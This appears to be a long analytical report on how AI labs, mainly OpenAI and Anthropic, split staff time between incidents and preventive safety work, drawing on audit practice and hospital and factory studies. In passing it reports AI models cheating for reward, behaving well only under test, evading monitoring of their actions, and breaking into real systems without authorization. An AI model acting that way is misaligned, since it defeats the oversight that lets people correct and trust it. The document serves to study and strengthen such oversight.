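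The auditor arrives four months later and reports to the board. She picks 20 monitoring gaps that the lab closed that year and checks who found each one, whether a challenger retested the fix, who settled any disagreement, and whether temporary limits stayed in place until the repair was ready. Executives had already told the directors that the lab closed these 20 gaps. If challengers retested only 12 of the fixes, the directors now learn that nobody independent checked the other eight.

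OpenAI's monitoring system went through part of this process when two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined it from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found several flaws, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI later told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's own staff may have retested them.

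### What internal auditors would do at a lab

Schuett applied all three lines to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) and later made a fuller case for internal audit. He argues that a lab's own evaluations might mislead its leaders because the lab may never have tested for a particular ability, its test results may not hold in ordinary use, or a model might detect a test and behave well only while it lasts.

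An internal auditor could compare the lab's list of tests with those of other companies and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. She could also try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show leaders how far to trust the results. Schuett also suggests that auditors serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire her for raising a concern could go to an auditor outside the management chain, who could take the matter to the board without making sensitive information public.

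*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the practical decisions, starting with what to audit. For the monitoring gap, an audit of the model would measure how often it tries something forbidden. An audit of the surrounding systems would test whether the alarm goes off and whether anyone responds, and an audit of governance would check whether the right person approved the launch. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched.

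The lab must also decide who does the auditing. Its own employees can handle secret material safely and know how the company operates, but outsiders may doubt that the lab can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent but would need access to the lab's most sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit on the lab's staff who brings in outside specialists when needed. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024, so a lab can start auditing before it has hired a full team. Engineers who move into audit from elsewhere in the lab should not review controls they recently helped to design.

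Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A lab releasing models at that pace would put out about three between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Software could check some controls continuously, such as whether the monitoring system records every session, but someone would also need to check that the software works.

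The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor may see. An auditor can learn from policies and system documents that the alarm is supposed to follow copies of the model, but needs test records, logs and conversations with staff to find out whether it does. Labs have the most reason to guard this information, so Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors supervised, time-limited access in sealed computing environments. Auditors who still can't see enough should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and why.

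Schuett accepts that internal audit has drawbacks. Researchers may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear an audit will expose flaws in their work. A serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He argues that the delay may be in the lab's own interest, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows how much a rushed launch can cost, but not that an auditor would have caught the mistakes.

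Auditors who formally answer to the board may also lose some independence, because executives often find informal ways to influence them. Few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI. Studies of other companies link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Schuett had no example at a frontier lab to study, and so had no direct evidence of how internal audit would work there.

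### Google's cap on operational work

The launch team may accept every objection and still have no time to act on it, and the three lines model has no rule to prevent this. Google has such a rule for its site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, says these engineers should spend no more than half their time on operational work, such as answering tickets, being on call and repetitive manual tasks. They spend the rest on engineering projects that make the service more reliable or automate the manual work.

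Google tracks how much operational work its teams do, partly by surveying engineers every quarter. When operational work takes up more than half of a team's time, its managers can pass the extra bugs and tickets to the managers of the product's developers, or put developers on call, until the share falls back to half. This gives developers a reason to build services that need less operational work, since they may have to do that work themselves.

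This differs from protecting time, because the urgent work the team gives up goes to somebody else. Take the invented team of ten from the earlier example, with 400 hours a week and 55 open defects. Each defect needs 4 hours of firefighting a week, or 220 hours for all 55. Under a 50% cap, the team does 200 hours and the developers do the other 20. The team uses its remaining 200 hours to fix ten defects for good, but ten new ones arrive, so the backlog stays at 55 and the developers keep getting 20 extra hours every week. If they respond by building more carefully and only eight new defects arrive each week, the backlog falls to 49 after three weeks, and the team can again do all the firefighting within its cap.

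Google's engineers reported spending an average of about 33% of their time on this kind of work, well below the cap. Individual answers ranged from none to 80%, so a company can meet its target on average while some staff have hardly any time for projects. The book advises managers to share the load more evenly when this happens. The figures are the engineers' own estimates and may be wrong.

A later Google book, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), recommends measuring this work in hours or minutes before, during and after any project to reduce it. It also describes a team that became overloaded when half its members left. Managers can use a cap to see when a team has too much urgent work, but they still need to find people to do the excess.

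The rule would be harder to apply to safety work. If a safety team passed its excess jailbreak reports to the launch team, the people judging them would have less experience with jailbreaks and more interest in closing the reports. The lab could give developers the repairs and leave safety specialists to decide whether each repair worked. It would also need a plan for weeks when everyone was busy. Google's book describes an extreme option in which reliability engineers hand on-call duty back to the developers. A safety team could do this only if the developers could contain a dangerous model themselves. Otherwise, the lab would have to restrict the model or shut it down.

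### Taking turns on duty

An engineer whose schedule leaves half the week free may still get little done if urgent messages keep interrupting her. Google's book recommends that people know when they arrive at work whether they will be handling interruptions or working on a project. Engineers shouldn't have to answer alerts while working on a project, or be expected to make progress on one while on duty.

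Google also limits time on call to a quarter of an engineer's hours, within the overall cap of half. If two people are on call each week, one as the main contact and one as backup, a team needs at least eight members to stay within that limit. The book estimates that dealing with an incident takes about six hours, including finding the cause and writing it up, so a 12-hour shift should bring no more than two incidents.

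A lab's specialist teams may be too small for this rotation. A team of four biosecurity experts with two on duty each week would spend half its time on call, which would reach the overall cap even without any tickets to handle. The lab could keep one person on duty instead of two, or train people from other teams to handle routine alerts.

Rotating engineers between emergencies and improvement work has an advantage over permanently assigning them to one or the other. An engineer who has spent a week dealing with false alarms knows which ones waste the most time, and can work on those the following week. But an incident may outlast a shift, and the next person then has to rely on written notes, which may leave out something the first person noticed but didn't think worth recording.

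### What laws and voluntary promises require

AI companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company, and give those people suitable resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.

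The Code divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it fills four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks they create. Another executive, who doesn't run those activities, supports and monitors them, and somebody such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can still choose how to organise and staff the assurance work.

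Under that division, an executive in charge of both research and safety, as Mia Glaese became at OpenAI in July 2026, could own the risks but could not also monitor them. OpenAI could give the monitoring to another executive, or argue that it meets the commitment in a different way, since the presumption describes only one way to comply. The resourcing commitment is also open to interpretation because it sets no minimum share of staff time or computing power.

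Some American measures rely more on outside checks. An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois' SB 315, can expose a neglected task, but it doesn't by itself give anyone time to finish it. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, although a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment. OpenAI says its new programme of outside assessors supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

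### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 have very different tasks. The table summarises these tasks, based on OpenAI's terms as quoted by thezvi, ITPro's reporting, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | A limit on its work |
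|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A second, broader study of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
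| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

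OpenAI's agreements with assessors have differed in how much the assessors can say publicly about the limits on their work. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its post. In the summer review of the monitoring system, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can say publicly when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to the pilot.

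Transluce can also report to OpenAI's board without going through management. It will give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. It will publish which of its access requests the company approved or refused, which will give readers some way to judge whether OpenAI withheld important evidence.

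Critics say the assessors still have too little access. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not control so much of an investigation into itself. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the restrictions largely matches the assessors' own. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

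Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise of such access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, according to Head Topics. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but he knew how such arrangements worked because he had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

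OpenAI has reasons to restrict access. CNA reported that labs fear evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Details of a monitoring flaw could also help somebody exploit it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disclosure. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw somebody could exploit, provided there is a deadline. Without one, a company could hold back an embarrassing report for as long as its repairs took.

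Secrecy is a weaker reason for limiting which employees assessors can interview on site. An assessor who studied the monitoring gap only through the lab's documents might see one successful test and a record marked "closed". The specialist who watched the alarm fail with 50 copies could correct that impression in a few minutes, but the assessor may not know to ask for her.

The agreements also leave out much of what an auditor would do. As thezvi points out, none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors mostly test models, evaluations and monitoring, so they are closer to challengers than to auditors. They might find that a monitoring system doesn't work without asking who approved the launch or whether that person had seen the test results. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information in early 2027 on how evaluation results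 affect release decisions, which would bring that study closer to an audit.

### More handovers and late findings

Having more people check a fix helps most when each checks it separately. Suppose the engineer, the specialist and the auditor would each miss one serious flaw in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same flaw only once in 125 cases. If the specialist and the auditor only read the engineer's test report, all three approvals rest on one test, and the two reviewers will probably miss whatever she missed.

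Handovers have the opposite effect, because the important detail in a warning can be lost at any of them. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving that detail, only 73% of warnings will be intact after three. Handovers also take time. In the example, the engineer has ten days before the launch. Suppose she needs three days for the fix, the specialist starts two days later and tests for two days, and the executive can meet them two days after that. Only one day is then left for any further repair. A challenger who had helped to plan the monitoring system might have found the problem months earlier, but she would then have been reviewing partly her own work.

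The auditor would arrive too late to affect this launch. She can still improve later launches by finding that the lab often skips retests, but only if the lab keeps using the same process. OpenAI disbanded one safety team in February 2026 and put the others under a new executive in July, so an annual audit might describe a team that no longer existed. Audit reports should therefore name a person responsible for correcting each fault, and the lab should name a replacement whenever that person moves.

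Audits also take up the time of the people they are meant to help. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits bring more interviews and document requests, which divert staff from safety and engineering work. In the invented team of ten, an audit that took 20 hours a week would mean one fewer permanent fix each week, so the team could recover unaided only if it had fewer than 45 open defects, instead of fewer than 50. An audit could therefore push a team that was barely recovering back into the capability trap. A lab could prevent this by counting the hours spent with auditors as operational work under a cap like Google's, and passing the same amount of firefighting to the developers while the audit lasts.

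## Does protected time get preventive work finished? Evidence from factories, hospitals and other firms

The capability trap predicts that preventive work will go unfinished unless somebody protects time for it. Organisations rarely provide a clean test of this, because a company that sets time aside usually changes other things too. The electronics division of an American carmaker came fairly close to one. From the late 1980s it ran two improvement programmes under the same executive, one in its factories and one in product development. The factory programme was a great success, but the product development programme missed most of its goals.

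### Two programmes under one executive

Repenning and Sterman picked the two programmes because their results were so different. They interviewed 56 people, from the executive to machine operators, and compared their accounts with the division's documents and factory data.

Before the factory programme, managers judged line supervisors every day on how many units each worker produced. Supervisors were afraid to stop a machine for maintenance, even when much of its output was faulty. They also kept large stocks of half-finished parts so a breakdown at one machine wouldn't stop the next. A new general manager traced one product through a plant and found that it took 18 days to make. Staff and machines added value to it for only about two hours, or 0.5% of that time.

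He toured the plants and asked why parts that had arrived in August were still waiting in May. In the first year, the time parts spent at the pilot plant fell by more than half. In the second year, he set up a four-person group at headquarters that made every plant calculate how much of its production time was useful. Nearly all supervisors and manufacturing engineers then took a two-day course, and nearly all operators took one the following year. Between 1988 and 1995, the average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. The plants needed so much less storage space that the division cancelled two of its five planned factories.

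After the executive was promoted to head the division, he wanted product development to increase its output by 50% within two years. A task force hired a consultant, studied other companies and designed a new process. It required engineers to settle what customers needed before starting detailed design, to add their reusable designs to a shared library, and to pass a review after each of six phases. Repenning and Sterman note that this programme followed the usual advice on organisational change more closely than the factory programme had.

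The engineers on the pilot projects kept all their existing work. "None of our old tasks went away", one of them said. Their computers couldn't run the new design software, and when better ones arrived, the rest of the company couldn't use the files they produced. The shared library was almost empty because nobody had had time to fill it. The engineers abandoned much of the process to launch on schedule.

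The executive in charge of the new process thought it had met 80% to 90% of its goals for using new tools, but less than 20% of its goals for recording customers' requirements, managing projects and making the process more rigorous. Engineers had therefore mostly adopted the part of the programme that could help them with their current design. None of those interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their job.

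Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to how long each programme took to pay off. Making a product in the factories never took more than a month, so the general manager had to support the programme for only a few months before the benefits were obvious. Those benefits also freed time for more improvement. A development project took over three years, and in the meantime engineers had launch dates to meet.

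Slow progress is also harder to notice. If defects halve every nine months, 60% of them are gone after a year. If they halve every three years, only 21% are gone, and a sceptical manager could easily put that down to luck or a change of staff.

Both programmes had dedicated staff and a powerful sponsor. As Repenning and Sterman describe them, neither reserved regular hours for the operators and engineers who had to do most of the work. The comparison suggests that dedicated staff and authority can be enough when improvements quickly free up time, but that otherwise people also need relief from other work. This evidence comes from one company, though, and many interviewees were explaining successes and failures they already knew about. The executive had also come up through manufacturing and may have understood factories better than design.

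### Nurses who fix the symptom

Some preventive work takes only minutes, because it just means telling the right person what went wrong. People under pressure often skip this too. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) followed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 166 problems that interrupted their work, such as missing medicines and broken equipment. In 93% of cases, the nurse found a way to keep caring for the patient and did nothing more.

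Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses did preventive work only 7% of the time, even counting any attempt to draw attention to a problem. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took several sets from another ward. This may have left the nurses there short, and nobody responsible for linen learned that there was too little of it. In a rarer case, an intensive care nurse moved a sleeping child to another ward in his specialised bed, which intensive care then needed back. The nurse who received the child returned the bed and also called the other nurse's manager so that it wouldn't happen again.

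At these rates a nurse would meet five or six problems in an eight-hour shift and report one every two or three shifts. The nurses worked hard. Of the ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift, nine stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per shift coping with problems that the hospital could have prevented. Most of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with everyday disruptions alone, and several took pride in doing so.

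Reporting problems was not separated from patient care in any way, since the same nurses were supposed to do both and had no time reserved for reporting. The study shows how little preventive work gets done under those conditions, but it has no comparison group of nurses with protected time. A third of the observation took place at one hospital. The researchers chose the other eight for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may do worse. The researchers may also have missed some reports that nurses made after the observer went home.

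Protected time would probably have solved only part of the problem. About nine in ten problems involved information or supplies that had not reached the nurse, often from another department. With a free half-hour, the night-shift nurse could have reported the missing linen, but she could not have made the laundry deliver more. Tucker and Edmondson saw that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were on the ward, and recommended that managers spend part of every shift there and follow up on what nurses told them.

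### Infection-control staff

A hospital can also give preventive work to people who have no patients of their own. In the 1970s, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied whether this reduced the infections that patients catch in hospital. Its Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) compared infection rates in 1970 with those in 1975 and 1976, using more than 339,000 patient records from 338 randomly chosen hospitals.

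In *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985) reported that the most effective programmes reduced infections by 32%. These programmes had a trained infection-control doctor and one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds. They monitored infections systematically, took steps to control them, and told surgeons how many of their patients' wounds became infected. In hospitals without an effective programme, infections rose by 18% over the same period.

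SENIC is good evidence for separate jobs, partly because it measured infections, not just how busy staff were. But the researchers did not randomly assign programmes to hospitals. Although they adjusted for other characteristics of the hospitals and their patients, a hospital that hired infection-control staff in 1972 may also have been more careful in ways the adjustments missed. The dedicated nurse was also only one part of the programme, so the study can't show what she would have achieved without the doctor or the reports to surgeons.

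CDC's 1992 summary *Public Health Focus* reports that only 0.2% of American hospitals in the mid-1970s had programmes that worked against all four main types of infection, and each type required different measures. The 32% estimate therefore probably combines results from hospitals that were each good at preventing some infections. Hospitals were actually preventing about 6% of infections at the time.

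By 1983 hospitals had put much more effort into infection control, but the share of infections they prevented had risen only to about 9%. *Public Health Focus* attributes this to incomplete programmes, such as those with too few infection-control nurses or no trained doctor. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) found that more hospitals now had effective programmes against pneumonia and against infections of the blood and urinary tract, but not against infected surgical wounds. Meanwhile, the share of hospitals that gave surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19% to 13%. This fits SENIC's finding that surgeons, who have to change how they operate to prevent wound infections, needed to see their results.

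Dedicated staff could justify their cost by preventing a small share of infections. *Public Health Focus* cites an estimate that a programme cost $60,000 a year for every 250 beds, in 1985 dollars, and paid for itself if it prevented about 6% of infections.

### What later hospital studies add

Later evidence mostly supports SENIC but doesn't isolate the effect of staffing any better. In *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper*, Talbot, Baliga and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 1.6 million days of patient care at one large teaching hospital. Infection rates were lower when the hospital had more infection-control staff and a doctor in the programme. Talbot and colleagues write on behalf of four American professional societies whose members do this work, so the societies have an interest in recommending more of it. The paper also argues that one specialist for every 250 beds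 is no longer enough, because hospitals have become larger and treat more complicated cases.

At one hospital in China, infections fell 22%, from 9.34 per 1,000 patient-days in 2015–2019 to 7.29 in 2020–2024. In 2020 the hospital had about one infection-control specialist for every 200 beds. It had also introduced other measures, and *A comparative analysis of cluster based interventions on healthcare-associated infections* acknowledges that the effect of staffing is hard to separate from other influences on infections.

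By contrast, *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* found that hospitals with more infection-control nurses and doctors per bed had more recorded infections. The researchers warn against concluding that the staff caused them. A larger team may find infections that a smaller one would miss, and a hospital with many infections may hire more staff in response. An AI lab that doubled its monitoring team could record more incidents the following year without being any less safe. It would do better to judge the team by a measure that doesn't depend on how hard people look, such as the number of flaws fixed and retested.

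Giving people a preventive job doesn't guarantee them time for prevention. Talbot and colleagues describe doctors who lead infection-control programmes while treating patients and end up acting as occasional consultants. Some nurses who direct such programmes also have to do a team member's routine work, which leaves them little time to plan. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, tries to prevent this with a rule that the infection-control doctor's duties are independent of clinical workload.

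During the COVID-19 pandemic, infections caught in American hospitals rose to levels not seen for several years. Talbot and colleagues say that attention to basic precautions had slipped in an overwhelmed health system, and that many programmes have just enough staff for routine prevention and can't handle an outbreak as well. Hospitals had separated the jobs but left little spare capacity, so a large enough emergency could still displace prevention.

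### When senior managers went to the wards

The nurses in the 2003 study needed someone who could deal with other departments. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013; journal version 2015) tested whether senior managers could fill that role, using a randomised study. From a random sample of 92 American hospitals, Tucker and Singer selected 24 to run an 18-month programme and used the other 68 for comparison. Twenty hospitals completed the programme, and 48 of the comparison hospitals completed the final survey.

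In each participating ward or department, senior managers such as the chief executive and the head of nursing watched staff at work for half an hour to two hours. They also held an open meeting about safety. The managers and some of the staff then discussed what they had found, decided what to do and told everyone else what had changed. A full cycle took about three months. The programme put people with authority in direct contact with people who knew about the problems, but it did not give nurses protected time or hire anyone to do preventive work.

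Tucker and Singer measured the programme's effect by asking nurses, before and after it, how strongly they agreed that quality and safety were improving. On a five-point scale, the average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in participating departments and stayed at 3.8 in the comparison hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, the programme lowered the score by 0.17 points.

Managers did visit 91% of the participating departments. On average, a department identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that nurses became frustrated when managers asked for their concerns and then left many unaddressed. If a department kept identifying 19 problems per cycle and could act on only 11, it would have 32 unaddressed after a year. An AI lab that invites safety warnings faster than it can handle them might similarly discourage people from giving more.

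Departments where senior managers took personal responsibility for more of the problems did better. According to the paper's text, the score rose by 0.79 points for each 23-percentage-point increase in the share of problems with a senior owner, but its regression table implies that 0.79 is the difference between senior managers owning none of the problems and owning all of them. On that reading, a 23-percentage-point increase would raise the score by about 0.18, roughly enough to cancel the programme's average harm.

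Departments also did better when more of the problems they solved were easy. In one of the most improved departments, the room where nurses prepared medicines was too small for two people. Managers saw this themselves and agreed with staff to move the work to a larger room. In an emergency department whose scores fell sharply, the manager spent an entire safety meeting getting staff to rank their problems, but the department solved none of them. Two other departments with falling scores could not work on a problem until an outside group, such as the hospital's safety committee, had confirmed it.

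These comparisons are much weaker than the randomised one, because the departments chose which problems to solve and who would be responsible. Managers may have taken personal charge in places that were already well run. Only 24 departments in eight hospitals had rated how easy and how serious their problems were. The percentage of problems a department acted on had no clear relationship with its score once Tucker and Singer controlled for senior ownership, which doesn't fit well with their view that action was what mattered.

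Another limitation is that the study could not use records of safety incidents, because hospitals would not share them. Nurses notice a bigger medicine room straight away, but they may never notice that the hospital has removed the cause of a rare and fatal mistake. The study found no benefit from solving the most serious problems, but it would be risky for an AI lab to leave those until last on that basis. The study does support fixing easy problems quickly while the harder work continues.

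Other trials of managers' rounds have also had mixed results. Tucker and Singer describe seven hospitals that started such a programme. Only two continued it for three years. Those two reported that staff opinions of safety had improved, but nobody reported what happened at the other five. At a veterans' hospital, staff opinions of safety got worse on two units with rounds, while they improved or held steady on two units without them. Another group of hospitals included rounds in a wider improvement programme and did no better than comparison hospitals on a variety of measures.

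### Separate units for new business

Management researchers have asked a similar question about new products, which a company's existing business tends to crowd out. O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) found that companies did better at new work when they gave it to a separate unit. Gibson and Birkinshaw (2004) found that a single unit could run its existing business well and also adapt to new demands.

Both studies concern innovation and business performance, not safety. A new product can succeed without changing the old one, so its developers may need little from their colleagues, but a safety team usually has to change the product everyone else is working on. A company can also see from its sales whether a new product has succeeded, but it has no such evidence when a safety measure prevents a rare accident. O'Reilly and Tushman's result therefore gives only limited support for a separate safety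 team. Gibson and Birkinshaw show that one unit can do two kinds of work, but not that people will keep up the less visible kind when a launch is late.

### When people need hours and when they need an owner

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to get protected hours, and most measured results other than how many preventive tasks people finished. They still give some guidance on what a lab should do when safety work stalls.

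Dedicated people or hours seem most useful for work that continues indefinitely and that staff can largely do themselves. Infection-control nurses could monitor infections without anyone's permission, and hospitals with the best programmes had fewer infections. Dedicated hours also matter when the benefits are slow to appear, as in product development at the carmaker. The head of the division supported the engineers there but did not take away any of their other work, and his authority did not make up for their lack of time.

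A named owner with authority matters more when the work depends on another department, a budget or a decision that staff can't make. A nurse with more free time still could not have changed the laundry's deliveries, but a manager who knew about the problem and considered it his to solve could have done so in one conversation. Knowing about a problem does not seem to be enough, since managers in the hospital rounds heard about 19 problems in a typical department and did nothing about eight of them.

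The engineer in the earlier example, whose monitoring tool was still half built at the end of the week, mainly needs time. But if she also needs records from the team that runs the company's network, and that team keeps postponing her request, two protected days a week won't be enough to get the tool finished. She also needs someone who can tell the network team to put her request first, and who will stay in the job until the tool is done. That could be difficult at a company that changes its safety leaders as often as OpenAI has.

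A lab could find out which of these it lacks by looking at the last 20 safety tasks that missed their deadlines. If 15 stalled because the people responsible were working on a launch or an outage, the lab should protect their time or hire someone else to do the work. If 15 were waiting for another team or an executive's decision, the lab should give each task an owner who can get an answer.

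## How labs divide effort between incidents and planned safety work

AI labs rarely publish lists of the safety tasks they finished late or not at all. Anthropic comes closest. In August 2026 it said it had halted much of its ordinary work that spring to repair its training environments and strengthen its security. It also publicly records the outcome of each goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a promise of computing power, which people familiar with the team involved say the company never kept.

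### Why Anthropic froze its training environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic's monitors were finding flaws faster than its staff could assess them. The company had begun building these monitors around the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had noticed only late in that model's training that the model tended to cheat for reward. Anthropic started with a handful of classifiers and later reviewed every environment automatically, both before and during a training run.

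If a lab automates the search for flaws and leaves the decisions to people, a better search can make the backlog longer. If monitors flag 60 environments a week and reviewers can decide 40, the backlog grows by 200 cases in ten weeks. The lab can hire more reviewers, accept fewer new environments, or get its engineers to build environments with fewer flaws. Anthropic's freeze stopped new environments for about a month, and the specification it introduced should have reduced flaws in later ones.

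A separate accident also led to the freeze. Anthropic found that some of its runs had trained a model on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the accident to several misconfigurations and along the way found other faults that had built up in messy code.

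Rebuilding the whole system, with technical protections against the same accident, was improvement work, whereas just correcting the misconfigurations and carrying on would have been firefighting. The freeze came about three months before the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems, so those incidents can't have prompted it. It was still partly reactive, because the backlog and the accidental training were already visible by April. A lab with worse monitors might have missed both problems and kept training.

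### Who found, fixed and approved

At Anthropic, automated monitors did most of the detection, and human reviewers judged what the monitors flagged. The environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared system, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic doesn't say who re-certified the repaired environments or whom those people reported to.

This division gives each task to people well placed to do it. An owner knows what her environment is supposed to teach, and a central team can see when 50 owners have made the same mistake. But if owners could certify their own repairs, the last check would add little. If the central team certified them, it would have been reviewing other people's work, but under pressure to end the freeze.

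The weak point was the reviewers who wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain why they did so. When cases pile up, dismissing a flag may be the quickest decision, because the alternative is to send the environment back to its owner and wait for a repair.

Tightening the criteria for dismissal, as Anthropic was doing in August, means owners have to examine more sound environments. Suppose monitors flag 100 environments, of which 60 are flawed. Lenient reviewers dismiss 40, including 6 flawed ones. Strict reviewers dismiss 25, including 1 flawed one. The strict reviewers catch 5 more flawed environments, but owners have to examine 16 sound ones instead of 6. More precise monitors would spare owners some of that work, and Anthropic expected to work more closely with them to improve the monitors' precision.

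The freeze got a large piece of preventive work finished, but its effect on the models' safety is much harder to determine. Anthropic suspects that its investment in better environments prevented more severe incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents it has found. Both are plausible, but the company had no copy of its production model trained on the unrepaired environments for comparison. The finding that over 10% of environments had problems describes their condition in April. To measure the improvement, Anthropic would need to repeat the same review some months later and recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

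Anthropic paused some training again that summer, stopping its higher-risk environments for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. The company said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The April repairs were aimed at what models learn, not what they can reach, so the second pause doesn't mean those repairs had failed. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review, which had also held up work in the spring.

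### Moving 150 engineers

The security effort alongside the freeze involved far more people. Anthropic's security team had concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing controls weren't built for. The company was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

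Moving about 150 product engineers to the effort added people quickly. If all of them had spent ten weeks on it, they would have done as much work as 30 people do in a year. A lab hiring 30 security engineers instead would have had to find and train them first, then wait a year for the same amount of work. Many of the product engineers presumably also knew the systems that needed changing, because they had built or used them.

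Some of the engineers' work should last without much further attention. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired old configurations, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The clusters will keep blocking outbound traffic after the engineers return to their old jobs, although their colleagues will probably ask for exceptions.

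Other results need people indefinitely. The company also began logging more activity on its machines so that it can see unexpected behaviour as it occurs. Temporarily reassigned staff can build such a system, but it needs a standing team to investigate what the logs show and keep the logging working as the machines change. The spring effort is therefore good evidence that a lab can finish one-off security work by temporarily reassigning people, but very weak evidence about whether a permanent share of staff time would get continuing work done.

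Borrowing staff also depends on leaders noticing the need. The spring effort largely missed the evaluations in which Anthropic's models later caused trouble. The company moved more employees to safety and security that autumn, which suggests that its permanent teams were again too small, or at least that its leaders thought so.

OpenAI's slowdown that summer took fewer people away from products than Anthropic's pause on most new features had in the spring. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security on its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It kept running smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer-facing products continued.

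OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model might have critical cyber abilities. These two developments had "added urgency" to work on monitoring, alignment and containment. So an emergency gave improvement work more resources, the opposite of what one would expect from the capability trap, probably because this emergency was public, severe and about safety. An outage that annoyed customers would have competed with that work for the same engineers.

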